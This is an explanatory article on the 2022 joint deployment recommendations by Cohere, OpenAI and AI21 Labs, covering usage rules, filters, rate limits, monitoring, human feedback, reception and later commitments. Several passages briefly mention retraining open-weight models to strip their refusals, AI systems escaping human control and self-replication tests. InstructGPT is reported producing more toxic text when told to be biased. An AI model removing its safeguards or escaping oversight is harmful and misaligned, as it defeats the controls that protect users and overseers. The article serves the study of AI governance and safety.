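# The 2022 best practices for deploying language models by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs

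## What did the three companies publish, and why in 2022?

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to AI language models, published a joint statement on how to deploy such models responsibly. Its full title is "Joint recommendation for language model deployment", and each company posted it on its own website under the heading "Best practices for deploying language models". The statement is under 500 words long and lists seven practices under three principles: prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.

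The companies called the practices "preliminary" in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), and addressed them to any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. They expected the recommendations to change substantially because the commercial uses were so new, and promised to revise them with "the broader community". Other organisations could write to an address at OpenAI to take part. The companies said they had drawn the principles from their own experience of offering models through an API, and hoped developers who released models in other ways would find them useful too. The method of release matters because it largely determines what a company can do about harm afterwards.

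### Language models and how they reach users

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. To write an answer, it calculates how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has those numbers and enough computing power can run the model.

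A model that predicts text well can summarise a report, answer a question or write computer code, depending on the user's instructions. This breadth creates a problem for a provider, meaning a company that makes an LLM available to others. Unlike the seller of a spam filter, a provider does not know even roughly what its customers will do with the product. They could use the same model to draft a newsletter or a thousand fraudulent emails.

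Under API (application programming interface) access, the model runs on the provider's computers, and a customer's software sends it text and receives the answer. Since every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can keep records, block certain content, cap the number of requests and close an account. Under open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, study or alter the model. The developer can attach a licence that forbids some uses, but it cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them.

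In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, published at Stanford University on 17 May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues observed that API access lets a developer monitor use and revoke access, while access to the weights allows deeper research, such as into new ways of training a finished model further. They added that a developer can combine the two by letting researchers work on the weights inside a computing environment that the developer controls.

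The joint statement came from companies that offered their models through APIs. Two of the measures it recommends, rate limits and monitoring for anomalous activity, only work if requests go through the provider. A developer that publishes weights could still write rules of use, test the model before release and document its weaknesses.

### The three companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, was the best known of the three companies in 2022, mainly for GPT-3, the LLM behind its API. As of late 2026, it is one of the world's leading AI developers, and its consumer products are far larger than its API business was when it signed the best practices.

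Cohere, based in Toronto, sold language models to businesses. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, described its models that week as generating, categorising and organising text. Cohere still sells to businesses, and also to governments. On 16 September 2026 it announced an agreement to combine with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

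Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that offered its own LLMs through an API in 2022. In May 2026, according to Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, the company announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling language models, which it said were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". The rest of the company works on Maestro, a system for managing AI agents.

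In 2022, then, the three were rivals with much the same product. They were also only part of the market. The technology news site VentureBeat, reporting the day after publication, counted five companies that were actively developing LLMs commercially: the three signatories, Google and Anthropic. (Google and Anthropic both supplied supportive quotations.)

### How developers released models by spring 2022

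By 2022, developers had spent three years improvising ways to release language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. It released a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model that November. This approach, in which a developer widens access one step at a time and looks for signs of harm before the next step, became known as staged release.

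OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an API but kept the weights private, so the stages of release now concerned who could use the model.

Liang and colleagues described how developers' release policies differed in May 2022. EleutherAI (a grassroots research collective), Meta and BigScience (a project led by the AI company Hugging Face) favoured broadly open release. OpenAI gave the general public access only through an API. Microsoft offered API access only to a restricted set of academic researchers. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher, but had released neither model.

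Publishing a paper is also a form of release. If the paper contains enough detail, a well-funded group can rebuild the model from it, so withholding the weights achieves little. Liang and colleagues raised this possibility, but thought that in practice papers did not include enough detail for a full reproduction.

Developers differed considerably in how they treated a researcher who wanted to look for bias in a model, or a fraudster who wanted to use one. These differences did not obviously depend on how powerful the models were. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had once deemed GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", yet developers were now releasing far more powerful models, and concluded that decisions to release or withhold models felt arbitrary.

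Some researchers had already asked the leading developers to agree on norms. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), a report in the translation industry's trade press, quotes a 2021 article in which Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic held that those at the cutting edge had "a unique ability and responsibility" to set norms for others to follow. Liang and colleagues wrote that the community "currently lacks norms on release". They proposed a review board for outside researchers' access to models and expressly left aside deployment to customers, which the joint statement addressed sixteen days later.

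### The argument for acting together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. That would give rivals a reason to agree on good practices instead of each adopting them alone.

They use "responsible development" to mean testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it if the results are bad. Their argument starts from the money and time this takes, which the company may never recover.

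In most industries, customers make up for this by avoiding dangerous products, courts by awarding damages, and regulators by setting rules. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker for AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, just as airline passengers can hardly inspect aviation software, so they cannot reward careful sellers. Harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. An LLM can similarly harm someone who receives a fraudulent email written with it.

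Competition makes it more expensive for a company to be careful. The first company to release a new kind of system may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce data, hardware and staff before its rivals. If so, six months of extra testing costs a company much more than the salaries it pays during that time.

Suppose two companies would each most like both to take the half-year. If only one does, it loses customers to the other. Each can foresee this, so each has a reason to hurry regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both may end up with a riskier product than either wanted. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain from restraint but each has an incentive to abandon it.

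According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if they gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and if they all lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little, and if a company that exploits the others' restraint gains little. From these five conditions, the researchers derived four steps that companies and others could take: correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and create incentives to follow ethical and safety standards.

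The argument depends heavily on the advantage of being first, as the authors acknowledged. Companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulations, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's. If that holds for AI, companies are under less pressure to cut corners. The authors therefore presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also assumed that companies are motivated only by profit, though they said they did not believe this and warned that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

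A published list of practices helps meet some of the five conditions. Each company can see what the others say they regard as decent conduct, which may build trust, and customers and journalists have something to hold a company to. The list does much less to reduce the temptation to ignore the practices. VentureBeat pointed out that there was no real way of enforcing the recommendations, even among the companies that signed them. Providers would gain about as much as before by skipping the expensive parts, and those that followed the recommendations had no assurance that their rivals would too.

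A simpler argument for cooperation does not depend on a race between developers. Providers of similar models run into similar problems. If one provider learns how spammers disguise their requests, the others will probably need the same knowledge soon, and without a published account they will have to learn it from their own incidents. Liang and colleagues made this point alongside the one about competition, writing that developers who do not share what they know bear "the economic and social costs of rediscovering certain harms". This argument supports the joint statement better than the one about competition, because publishing lessons about misuse is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, and it helps other providers even if some of them share nothing in return. OpenAI had published an account of its own experience in March 2022, and one of the statement's seven practices is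 for every provider to do the same.

It is unclear how much the 2019 paper influenced the joint statement, which cites no sources and does not mention competition. Liang and colleagues did cite the paper for the claim that companies underinvest in responsible AI when they have strong reasons to move fast, and they thanked Miles Brundage, who co-wrote it, for comments on their draft. The argument was therefore circulating among people close to the subject in the weeks before 2 June.

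The companies said they published the principles because a powerful technology needs careful deployment. "Computers that can read and write are here", they wrote in their introduction. They also hoped that other providers would learn from the principles and adopt them, and they wanted to advance public discussion. VentureBeat speculated that providers could see European regulation coming and might be aligning themselves with it early, but nothing in the joint statement supports or contradicts this.

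### Who wrote it

Little about the drafting is public. The PDF that OpenAI hosts gives the date and the names of the three companies but doesn't name any individuals. OpenAI's web page lists "OpenAI" as the author. Cohere published its version on its own site the same day, according to a reprint, Machine Learning Times' *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models* (2022). Plushcap's *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*, an entry in an index of company blogs, credits Cohere's version to the "Cohere Team". The introductions differ slightly. OpenAI and Cohere used the line about computers that can read and write, while AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* goes almost straight to the recommendations.

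Some outsiders probably knew of the joint statement before the public did, because VentureBeat listed four supporting organisations the day after publication. It is unclear whether any of them changed the text. The companies also did not say in their announcement which of them had proposed the project, how long they had worked on it, or whether they had asked other providers to sign and been refused.

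## What do the three principles ask a provider to do?

Most of the seven practices are given in one sentence of instruction and one of examples, so a provider has to work out the details itself. OpenAI already followed most of them by June 2022. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI's March 2022 account of two years of running an API, describes the experience behind several of them.

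### Prohibiting misuse

The first practice is to publish usage guidelines, the provider's rules on what users may not do with the model. The rules should forbid "material harm to individuals, communities, and society", for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). They should also name the fields where using the model needs extra scrutiny, and ban some uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion.

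OpenAI had such rules before the joint statement. When it ended the waitlist for its API in November 2021, OpenAI (2021) listed nine kinds of forbidden content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content partly because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

Honest customers can learn the limits from written rules, and the provider can cite those rules when it closes an account. But rules don't stop people who ignore them, and a provider can only write rules against misuse it has thought of. OpenAI had prepared mainly for the risks that researchers predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 or malware from Codex, its model for writing code. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and their aims were much more varied than the predicted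 risks. Some wanted spam promoting dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. Neither was prominent in OpenAI's first risk assessments, and the company admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. OpenAI did not break the total down by type of misuse, and it could only count the people it caught.

The second practice is to build systems that enforce the rules. The companies suggested rate limits, content filters, application approval and monitoring for anomalous activity.

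A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make, or how much text they can generate, in a given period. It slows bulk abuse without anyone having to judge the content, but a customer with several accounts may get several allowances. OpenAI had also capped the length of each output, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it piloted longer outputs, it found that the caps had little effect on violations. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

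A content filter is a separate model that reads text going into or out of the LLM and estimates how likely that text is to belong to a forbidden category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built its filter. People label example texts according to detailed definitions, and the filter learns from the labels. The developers then run the filter on real traffic and send a selection of that traffic back for labeling.

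Providers have to choose carefully which texts people review, because forbidden content is rare. Among the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm, so a person reading 10,000 at random would find about four. The team therefore added texts that the current filter rated as probably forbidden, or for which its rating was least certain. They found up to 22 times more examples in rare categories this way.

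Filters also make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues then added 69,000 artificial training examples, which were insulting sentences about either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. From these, the filter could learn that neither a negative word nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. Its score rose from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both catching hateful text and leaving other text alone.

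Application approval, or pre-launch review, means that the provider checks a customer's product before it goes live. In 2020 OpenAI published the questions it asked. Did it support this kind of use? How open-ended and how risky was the application? Who would use it, and how would the customer deal with misuse? An application that lets anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject is especially easy to abuse, while a narrow topic, short outputs or a person who checks each text makes it safer. The review form that OpenAI used also required a video of the product handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants usually heard back within two business days. A reviewer sees only what the customer chooses to show, though, and the customer can change the product later. (OpenAI dropped the requirement before the end of 2022.)

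Monitoring for anomalous activity means looking for accounts that behave unusually, such as those whose traffic suddenly jumps or that send thousands of nearly identical requests. It can reveal misuse that no single text would show. However, normal behaviour is hard to define for a product that customers use for almost anything. Each provider also sees only its own traffic, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of an operation.

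### Mitigating unintentional harm

The third principle is to reduce harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as inventing facts or repeating stereotypes. The companies recommended evaluating the model, reducing bias in its training text and learning from human feedback.

Developers evaluate a model by scoring its outputs on a set of test inputs, often a benchmark, which is a standard set that lets them compare models. OpenAI found that existing benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some covered only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offence together as toxicity. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. Others left out types of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. A model could therefore do well on the benchmarks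 and still cause the problems OpenAI saw in practice. OpenAI was developing its own tests to address this.

The second method is to remove some of the training text before an LLM learns from it, because that text includes its writers' prejudices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe one earlier technique. Researchers write a list of offensive phrases, use an existing model to find the documents most likely to lead to those phrases, and delete the documents. The models they then trained produced less harmful text but became slightly worse at predicting language. Filtering to reduce toxicity can also leave a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in March 2022, along with the fact that it had filtered GPT-3's training text less aggressively than it might have because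 it had first seen the model as an internal research project.

Learning from human feedback takes place after this basic training. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions better, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer.
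3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training process adjusted the language model so that its scores rose.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on two tests of bias.

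InstructGPT did much less to prevent deliberate misuse. In most cases it did what the user asked, even if the result could cause harm. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions well is also easier to use for convincing misinformation. The companies were therefore right to put the method under unintentional harm, at least in the form OpenAI used in early 2022.

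The fourth practice is to document the weaknesses that remain, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and to give advice on using the model safely for particular purposes. The companies recommended this because, in some cases, no amount of prevention can completely rule out harm. OpenAI had already described GPT-3's biases in a model card, a short document about a model's properties and faults. A programmer who knows that a model writes insecure code can check the code before using it. But a provider can only document the faults it has found, and people using an application built on the model may never see the document.

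### Collaborating with stakeholders

The fifth practice is to build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, so that models do not reinforce biases or work badly for some groups. InstructGPT is an example of why this matters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and most of the prompts came from customers OpenAI had chosen from a waitlist. That list began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. The researchers acknowledged that this fairly narrow group defined a good answer for everyone who later used the model.

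The companies did not specify whose input a provider should seek or how to use that input. OpenAI did have some arrangements of this kind, giving selected academics access to its models and offering subsidised credits to outside researchers who studied bias and misuse.

Under the sixth practice, providers publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. OpenAI did this in a March 2022 post, whose finding about length caps could have kept another provider from relying on them. The companies did not say how much detail to give. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but the only figure it gave for misuse was "hundreds of actors". Providers have a reason for some restraint, since a precise account of how they detect spammers would also help spammers avoid detection.

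The seventh practice is to treat all labor in the language model supply chain with respect. Content filters and learning from human feedback both depend on data labelers, whom companies pay to read and classify text, often through outside firms. Someone has to read examples of graphic violence and sexual content involving minors to train a filter that recognises them. The companies recommended high standards for in-house reviewers' working conditions and "well-specified standards" for outside firms, including a right for labelers to opt out of a task. That right does little to protect workers who lose income by using it. The companies did not mention pay, psychological support or limits on exposure to disturbing text, although in March OpenAI had described labelers' mental health as a challenge for the whole industry.

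### An example: thousands of fake reviews

A firm might use a language model to write several thousand favourable reviews of its products, each apparently by a different customer. Subscribers to Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool for generating reviews, may well have done something similar. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a complaint against the company. *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* alleges that one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, and that another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. The FTC did not name the model behind the service.

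If the firm uses a model through an API, its plan violates the usage guidelines. Fake reviews are a kind of fraud, and OpenAI's 2021 rules prohibited false or misleading content. But the firm can choose not to tell the provider its purpose.

Application approval might stop the plan if the firm describes it honestly. But the firm could instead say its product helps shoppers turn their notes into reviews, and the provider would have no obvious reason to refuse. The FTC came to a similar view on 22 December 2025 when, under new leadership, it withdrew the order that had barred Rytr from offering such a service. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that people can use the tool to draft honest reviews, and noted that the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published false reviews drafted with it.

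The content filter would probably let the reviews through. OpenAI's 2022 filter looked for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and an enthusiastic review of dog shampoo contains none of these. A special filter for fake reviews might not work either, because the text alone does not show whether the writer bought the product. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 that ChatGPT had written, with some deliberate spelling mistakes. The participants classified 50.8% correctly, about the same as guessing, and LLMs did no better. The sample of reviews was small, but the result suggests that a shop should check whether a reviewer bought the product, as Meng and colleagues recommend. An API provider has an advantage over a shop because it can see the instructions as well as the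 review, and a request for 500 reviews by 500 invented customers is unlikely to have an innocent purpose.

Rate limits would not help much. The subscriber with 39,200 reviews in a month averaged fewer than one a minute, a pace that many legitimate businesses would exceed. The cost would not deter the firm either. Ten thousand reviews of 60 words come to roughly 800,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that providers bill for. OpenAI's review form listed a price of about $60 per million tokens for its davinci model, so the reviews would cost just under $50, plus a charge for the instructions.

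Monitoring is the most promising of the four tools. One Rytr subscriber generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in about a dozen cities, a pattern that is easy to recognise in the records. The provider of the underlying model might still miss it, because a writing service sends thousands of subscribers' requests through a single API account. To trace misuse to one person, the provider needs an identifier for each end user, which OpenAI later required developers to send. The provider could then close the account or make the service do so. By then, the subscriber might already have most of the reviews and could generate the rest through a competitor.

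### The same request with open weights

The firm could instead download a model. In August 2025 OpenAI itself released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

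OpenAI can't use any of the four enforcement tools, because no request reaches it. The firm needs nobody's approval, can run the model day and night, and is unlikely to install a filter that blocks its own requests. The written usage guidelines still exist. For the smaller model, OpenAI's *Usage Policy* essentially requires users to comply with the law. That still covers the firm in the United States, where a 2024 federal rule prohibits fake reviews. The FTC reminded companies of the rule around the time it dropped the Rytr order, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's article *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). But the regulator, rather than the model's provider, would have to find the firm.

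A developer of open weights can more easily follow the practices that apply before release. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training text for gpt-oss, trained the models to refuse many kinds of request, tested them and documented the results. These steps could deter a casual user but offer little protection against someone who asks for one plausible review at a time. A developer of open weights can also consult widely and treat its labelers well, but it will find it harder to disclose lessons about misuse because it no longer sees what people do with the model.

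The three companies hoped that their principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy". That fairly describes the advice on unintentional harm and most of the advice on collaboration. But if a provider releases a model's weights openly, only a set of written rules remains of the principle on misuse, and the companies suggested nothing to replace the tools the provider loses.

### What the companies left out

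The companies called their recommendations preliminary, but several omissions still limit what the recommendations could achieve. The most important may be that the companies set no threshold at which a provider should withhold a model. A provider could find serious faults, document them carefully, release the model anyway and still be following the recommendations.

OpenAI's later handling of gpt-oss is an example of using a threshold. Before release, the company tested whether the larger model reached what it calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. It also trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in the first two areas, to see how far an attacker could get. Those versions did not reach the "High" level.

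The companies also did not recommend outside audits, so each provider writes its own rules, runs its own tests and judges its own results. They set no deadlines, did not require providers to report incidents to a public authority, and attached no penalty to ignoring the practices. They wrote that enforcement systems "may include" the four tools, so a provider can follow the practices without using any of them.

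The companies also left out catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. The harms they named are spam, fraud, astroturfing, discrimination, bias and insecure code. OpenAI, at least, had considered larger dangers. Its 2018 charter expressed concern that the last stages of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The companies didn't explain the omission, but they may have left such risks out because the misuse that providers were seeing in 2022 was more mundane, or because three companies could agree more easily on a short list.

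## How was the statement received, and what came after it?

Five organisations supplied quotations for OpenAI to publish beneath the joint statement. All five welcomed the recommendations, but none promised to follow them.

Anthropic wrote that LLMs have "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step towards minimising harm. Microsoft said the industry had to keep sharing best practices, and welcomed "this and other efforts". Google stressed the need to analyse models and training data for bias and other harms, and described the principles as "a thoughtful step taken by these AI providers". John Bansemer, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought the principles were an important contribution to a global conversation, and CSET repeated its support in a sentence on its website. Percy Liang, who directed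 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), commended the companies for taking a first step but had a reservation about how they had taken it.

VentureBeat wrote that the endorsements might indicate an emerging consensus among commercial developers. If so, the consensus was about aims, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all had their own language models and could have committed to any of the seven practices, but did not. Microsoft's approval was also unsurprising because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

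Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had hoped that their advice would also be useful to developers of open models, but the best-known of those developers, Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, were not among its public supporters when it was published. All three favoured open release. OpenAI did not explain their absence in its announcement.

### Liang's reservation and the proposed review board

Liang wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed norms. He added that people had to be able to regard the process as legitimate, even if it produced a good result.

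He and three co-authors had given their reasons sixteen days earlier. Liang and colleagues argued that no single organisation can foresee every risk of a model that others will adapt to their own purposes. Even a company that could foresee most of today's risks, and had good reason to fix them, might later lose the ability or the will to do so. They therefore thought it more urgent to settle how the community should decide on release policies than which policy was best.

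The joint statement does poorly by this standard. Three companies wrote the recommendations and then invited comments by email, but they gave outsiders no procedure for challenging any of the seven practices or adding another.

Liang and colleagues had proposed a review board that would consider researchers' requests for access to models. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how much of its training text a model has memorised. Under the proposal, the request would go through five steps:

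1. The developer announces which models are available and which research questions it considers most important.
2. The researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, which explains the goal, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including one from the developer, judge the scientific merit, the importance of the question and the ethics plan. They can ask questions and negotiate a different kind of access. The board then recommends that the developer approve, reject or defer the request.
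4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board would include technical experts and people who study technology's social effects. Liang and colleagues expected the public to distrust a board dominated by developers, but feared that a board without developers would achieve little. They hoped that norms would emerge from many decisions on individual cases, since it is easier to judge one researcher's plan for one model than to agree on a general rule.

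The obvious weakness is that the developer has the final say and could ignore the board whenever a recommendation was inconvenient. Liang and colleagues replied that the wider community would know when a developer had done so, and that the discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind. A developer that cared little about its reputation could still ignore the board.

The proposal could not have replaced the joint statement because it covered only research access. A provider with thousands of customers could hardly send each of their applications to three reviewers. The companies' seven practices did not include access for outside researchers, so the proposal and the statement would have worked well together.

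### VentureBeat's criticism and the case for a first text

VentureBeat published the most substantial criticism in 2022. It objected to the lack of enforcement and said the recommendations "remain rather abstract". The second objection is fair, because a provider that set one very generous rate limit could say it had followed the advice on enforcement, and nobody could use the text to prove otherwise. VentureBeat also expected the practices on collaboration to be the hardest to follow, citing as an example Google's conduct in the dispute that ended with the dismissal of the former heads of its AI ethics team.

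It said the companies might be trying to get ahead of European regulation, and called this "soft compliance". VentureBeat expected the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, to affect companies worldwide from around 2025, as the EU's data protection regulation had after 2018. Other published criticism from 2022 is scarce. Slator, for example, summarised the seven practices without objecting to any of them.

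An abstract, voluntary text may still be worth publishing if others later turn it into firm rules. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) described how this could happen in four steps: companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform formal standards, and governments write the standards into law. They added that the steps often happen in parallel.

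To find out which practices already had support, the researchers sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that developers should monitor how people use their systems. The researchers suspected that agreement was so high partly because the statements were abstract. They called this "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details of practices that already had broad support. The three companies could defend their own best practices in the same way, as long as someone works out the details.

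Schuett and colleagues cited the joint statement as an example of developers proposing best practices, as a source on ways to deploy a model, and as evidence that OpenAI already monitored its deployed systems. The last use is questionable because recommending a practice does not prove that a company follows it, although they also cited OpenAI's more detailed account of its work on misuse. None of the 50 statements in their survey concerned data labelers or diverse teams. Respondents raised those subjects only when suggesting practices that the survey had missed.

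*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses highly capable models that might be able to endanger public safety, which it calls frontier models. It cites the joint statement, along with documents from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as an example of practices that developers could pilot. Such practices might then become national and international standards and eventually legal requirements. There are precedents for this. EU product safety law, for example, has relied on standards to supply the technical details since the 1980s.

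But Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the best models of 2023 as well. They wanted governments to require information from developers and be able to enforce safety standards, possibly through licences. Some of the many co-authors were from OpenAI and Cohere's research lab, so the citation does not show that the statement had reached a wholly new audience.

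### The voluntary agreements of 2023

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had promised to revise their recommendations with the broader community. The larger agreements that followed in 2023 came from other groups.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere and seven other companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the signatories in both groups, and AI21 Labs is not among them.

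Cohere accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which contains eight commitments, several of them similar to the 2022 practices. Companies promise to test their models, report the models' limitations and unsuitable uses, study bias, and share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. They share that information mainly with other companies and governments, whereas the joint statement recommended telling the public.

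Other commitments go well beyond the joint statement. Companies agree to use outside experts in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also agree to protect unreleased weights from theft, reward people who report faults, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The tests must address biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself, none of which Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs mentioned in 2022. The commitments do not include enforcing usage guidelines against customers or protecting data labelers. Those on particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's current best.

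The signatories of the White House commitments intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Schuett and colleagues had described this path from voluntary practice to law, but the published commitments do not mention the joint statement. The nearest connection is in Plushcap's summary of Cohere's announcement, *Cohere joins enterprise-focused cohort on White House AI commitments*, which also mentions Cohere's work with other companies on best practices for LLMs. This suggests that Cohere saw the two efforts as related, but not that officials drew on the earlier one.

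In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to senators that October, Cohere said it was the only LLM developer to have signed both the White House commitments and a Canadian government code of conduct. The submission did not mention the joint statement. Cohere also told the senators that "stoking existential fear of AI has been a distraction", a few weeks after accepting commitments that included tests for self-replication.

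On 26 July 2023, OpenAI and three of the statement's supporters, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced a new industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, 2023). The founders wanted to identify best practices and share what they learned about risks, which were also aims of the joint statement. They also planned an advisory board, funding, a research programme and a public library of tests, which would give the cooperation a permanent organisation. Membership was open only to developers of frontier models, which the founders defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Cohere and AI21 Labs were not founding members.

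Four of the companies involved in the 2022 announcement later founded a body to write best practices. They named the Partnership on AI and MLCommons as earlier initiatives they hoped to build on, but did not present the joint statement as a forerunner.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from companies, universities, the media and civil society, produced the text that most resembles the joint statement. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published on 24 October 2023, lists 22 guidelines for companies that deploy foundation models, a broader category that includes LLMs. Under the guidelines, providers should restrict unsafe uses, monitor deployed systems, evaluate models before release and give documentation to the businesses that build on them. They should also report incidents, seek feedback from affected people and source all labor responsibly, including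 data labeling. Of the joint statement's seven practices, only the advice to build diverse teams has no close equivalent in the guidance.

The Partnership also filled some gaps the three companies had left. It recommended more precautions for models that are more capable or more widely available, and included advice for developers who release weights openly. It recommended restricting access to frontier models until the provider had demonstrated adequate safeguards. It also called for outside evaluation and for rules on when to withdraw a model from use.

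Liang would have had fewer objections to how the Partnership wrote its guidance. Partnership on AI (2023) described a year of meetings and workshops with companies, academics and civil society groups, followed by almost three months of public comment. Its incomplete list of organisations whose staff it had consulted included OpenAI, but not Cohere or AI21 Labs. The best argument for having published something short in 2022 is that three companies can agree on a page of text in far less time than this process took.

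The Partnership did not trace its work to the joint statement either. Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, a post from the start of the project in April 2023, says the project builds on the organisation's own earlier work, including a 2021 paper on the risks of publishing AI research. By November 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) was offering a version of the guidance to inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a clear attempt to turn voluntary guidance into official rules, starting from the Partnership's text.

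### Laws in Europe and the United States

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include LLMs, began to apply in August 2025, about when VentureBeat had expected. A provider must prepare technical documentation that explains how it trained and tested its model and includes the acceptable use policy. It must give this documentation to regulators on request and a version of it to businesses that build the model into their own products.

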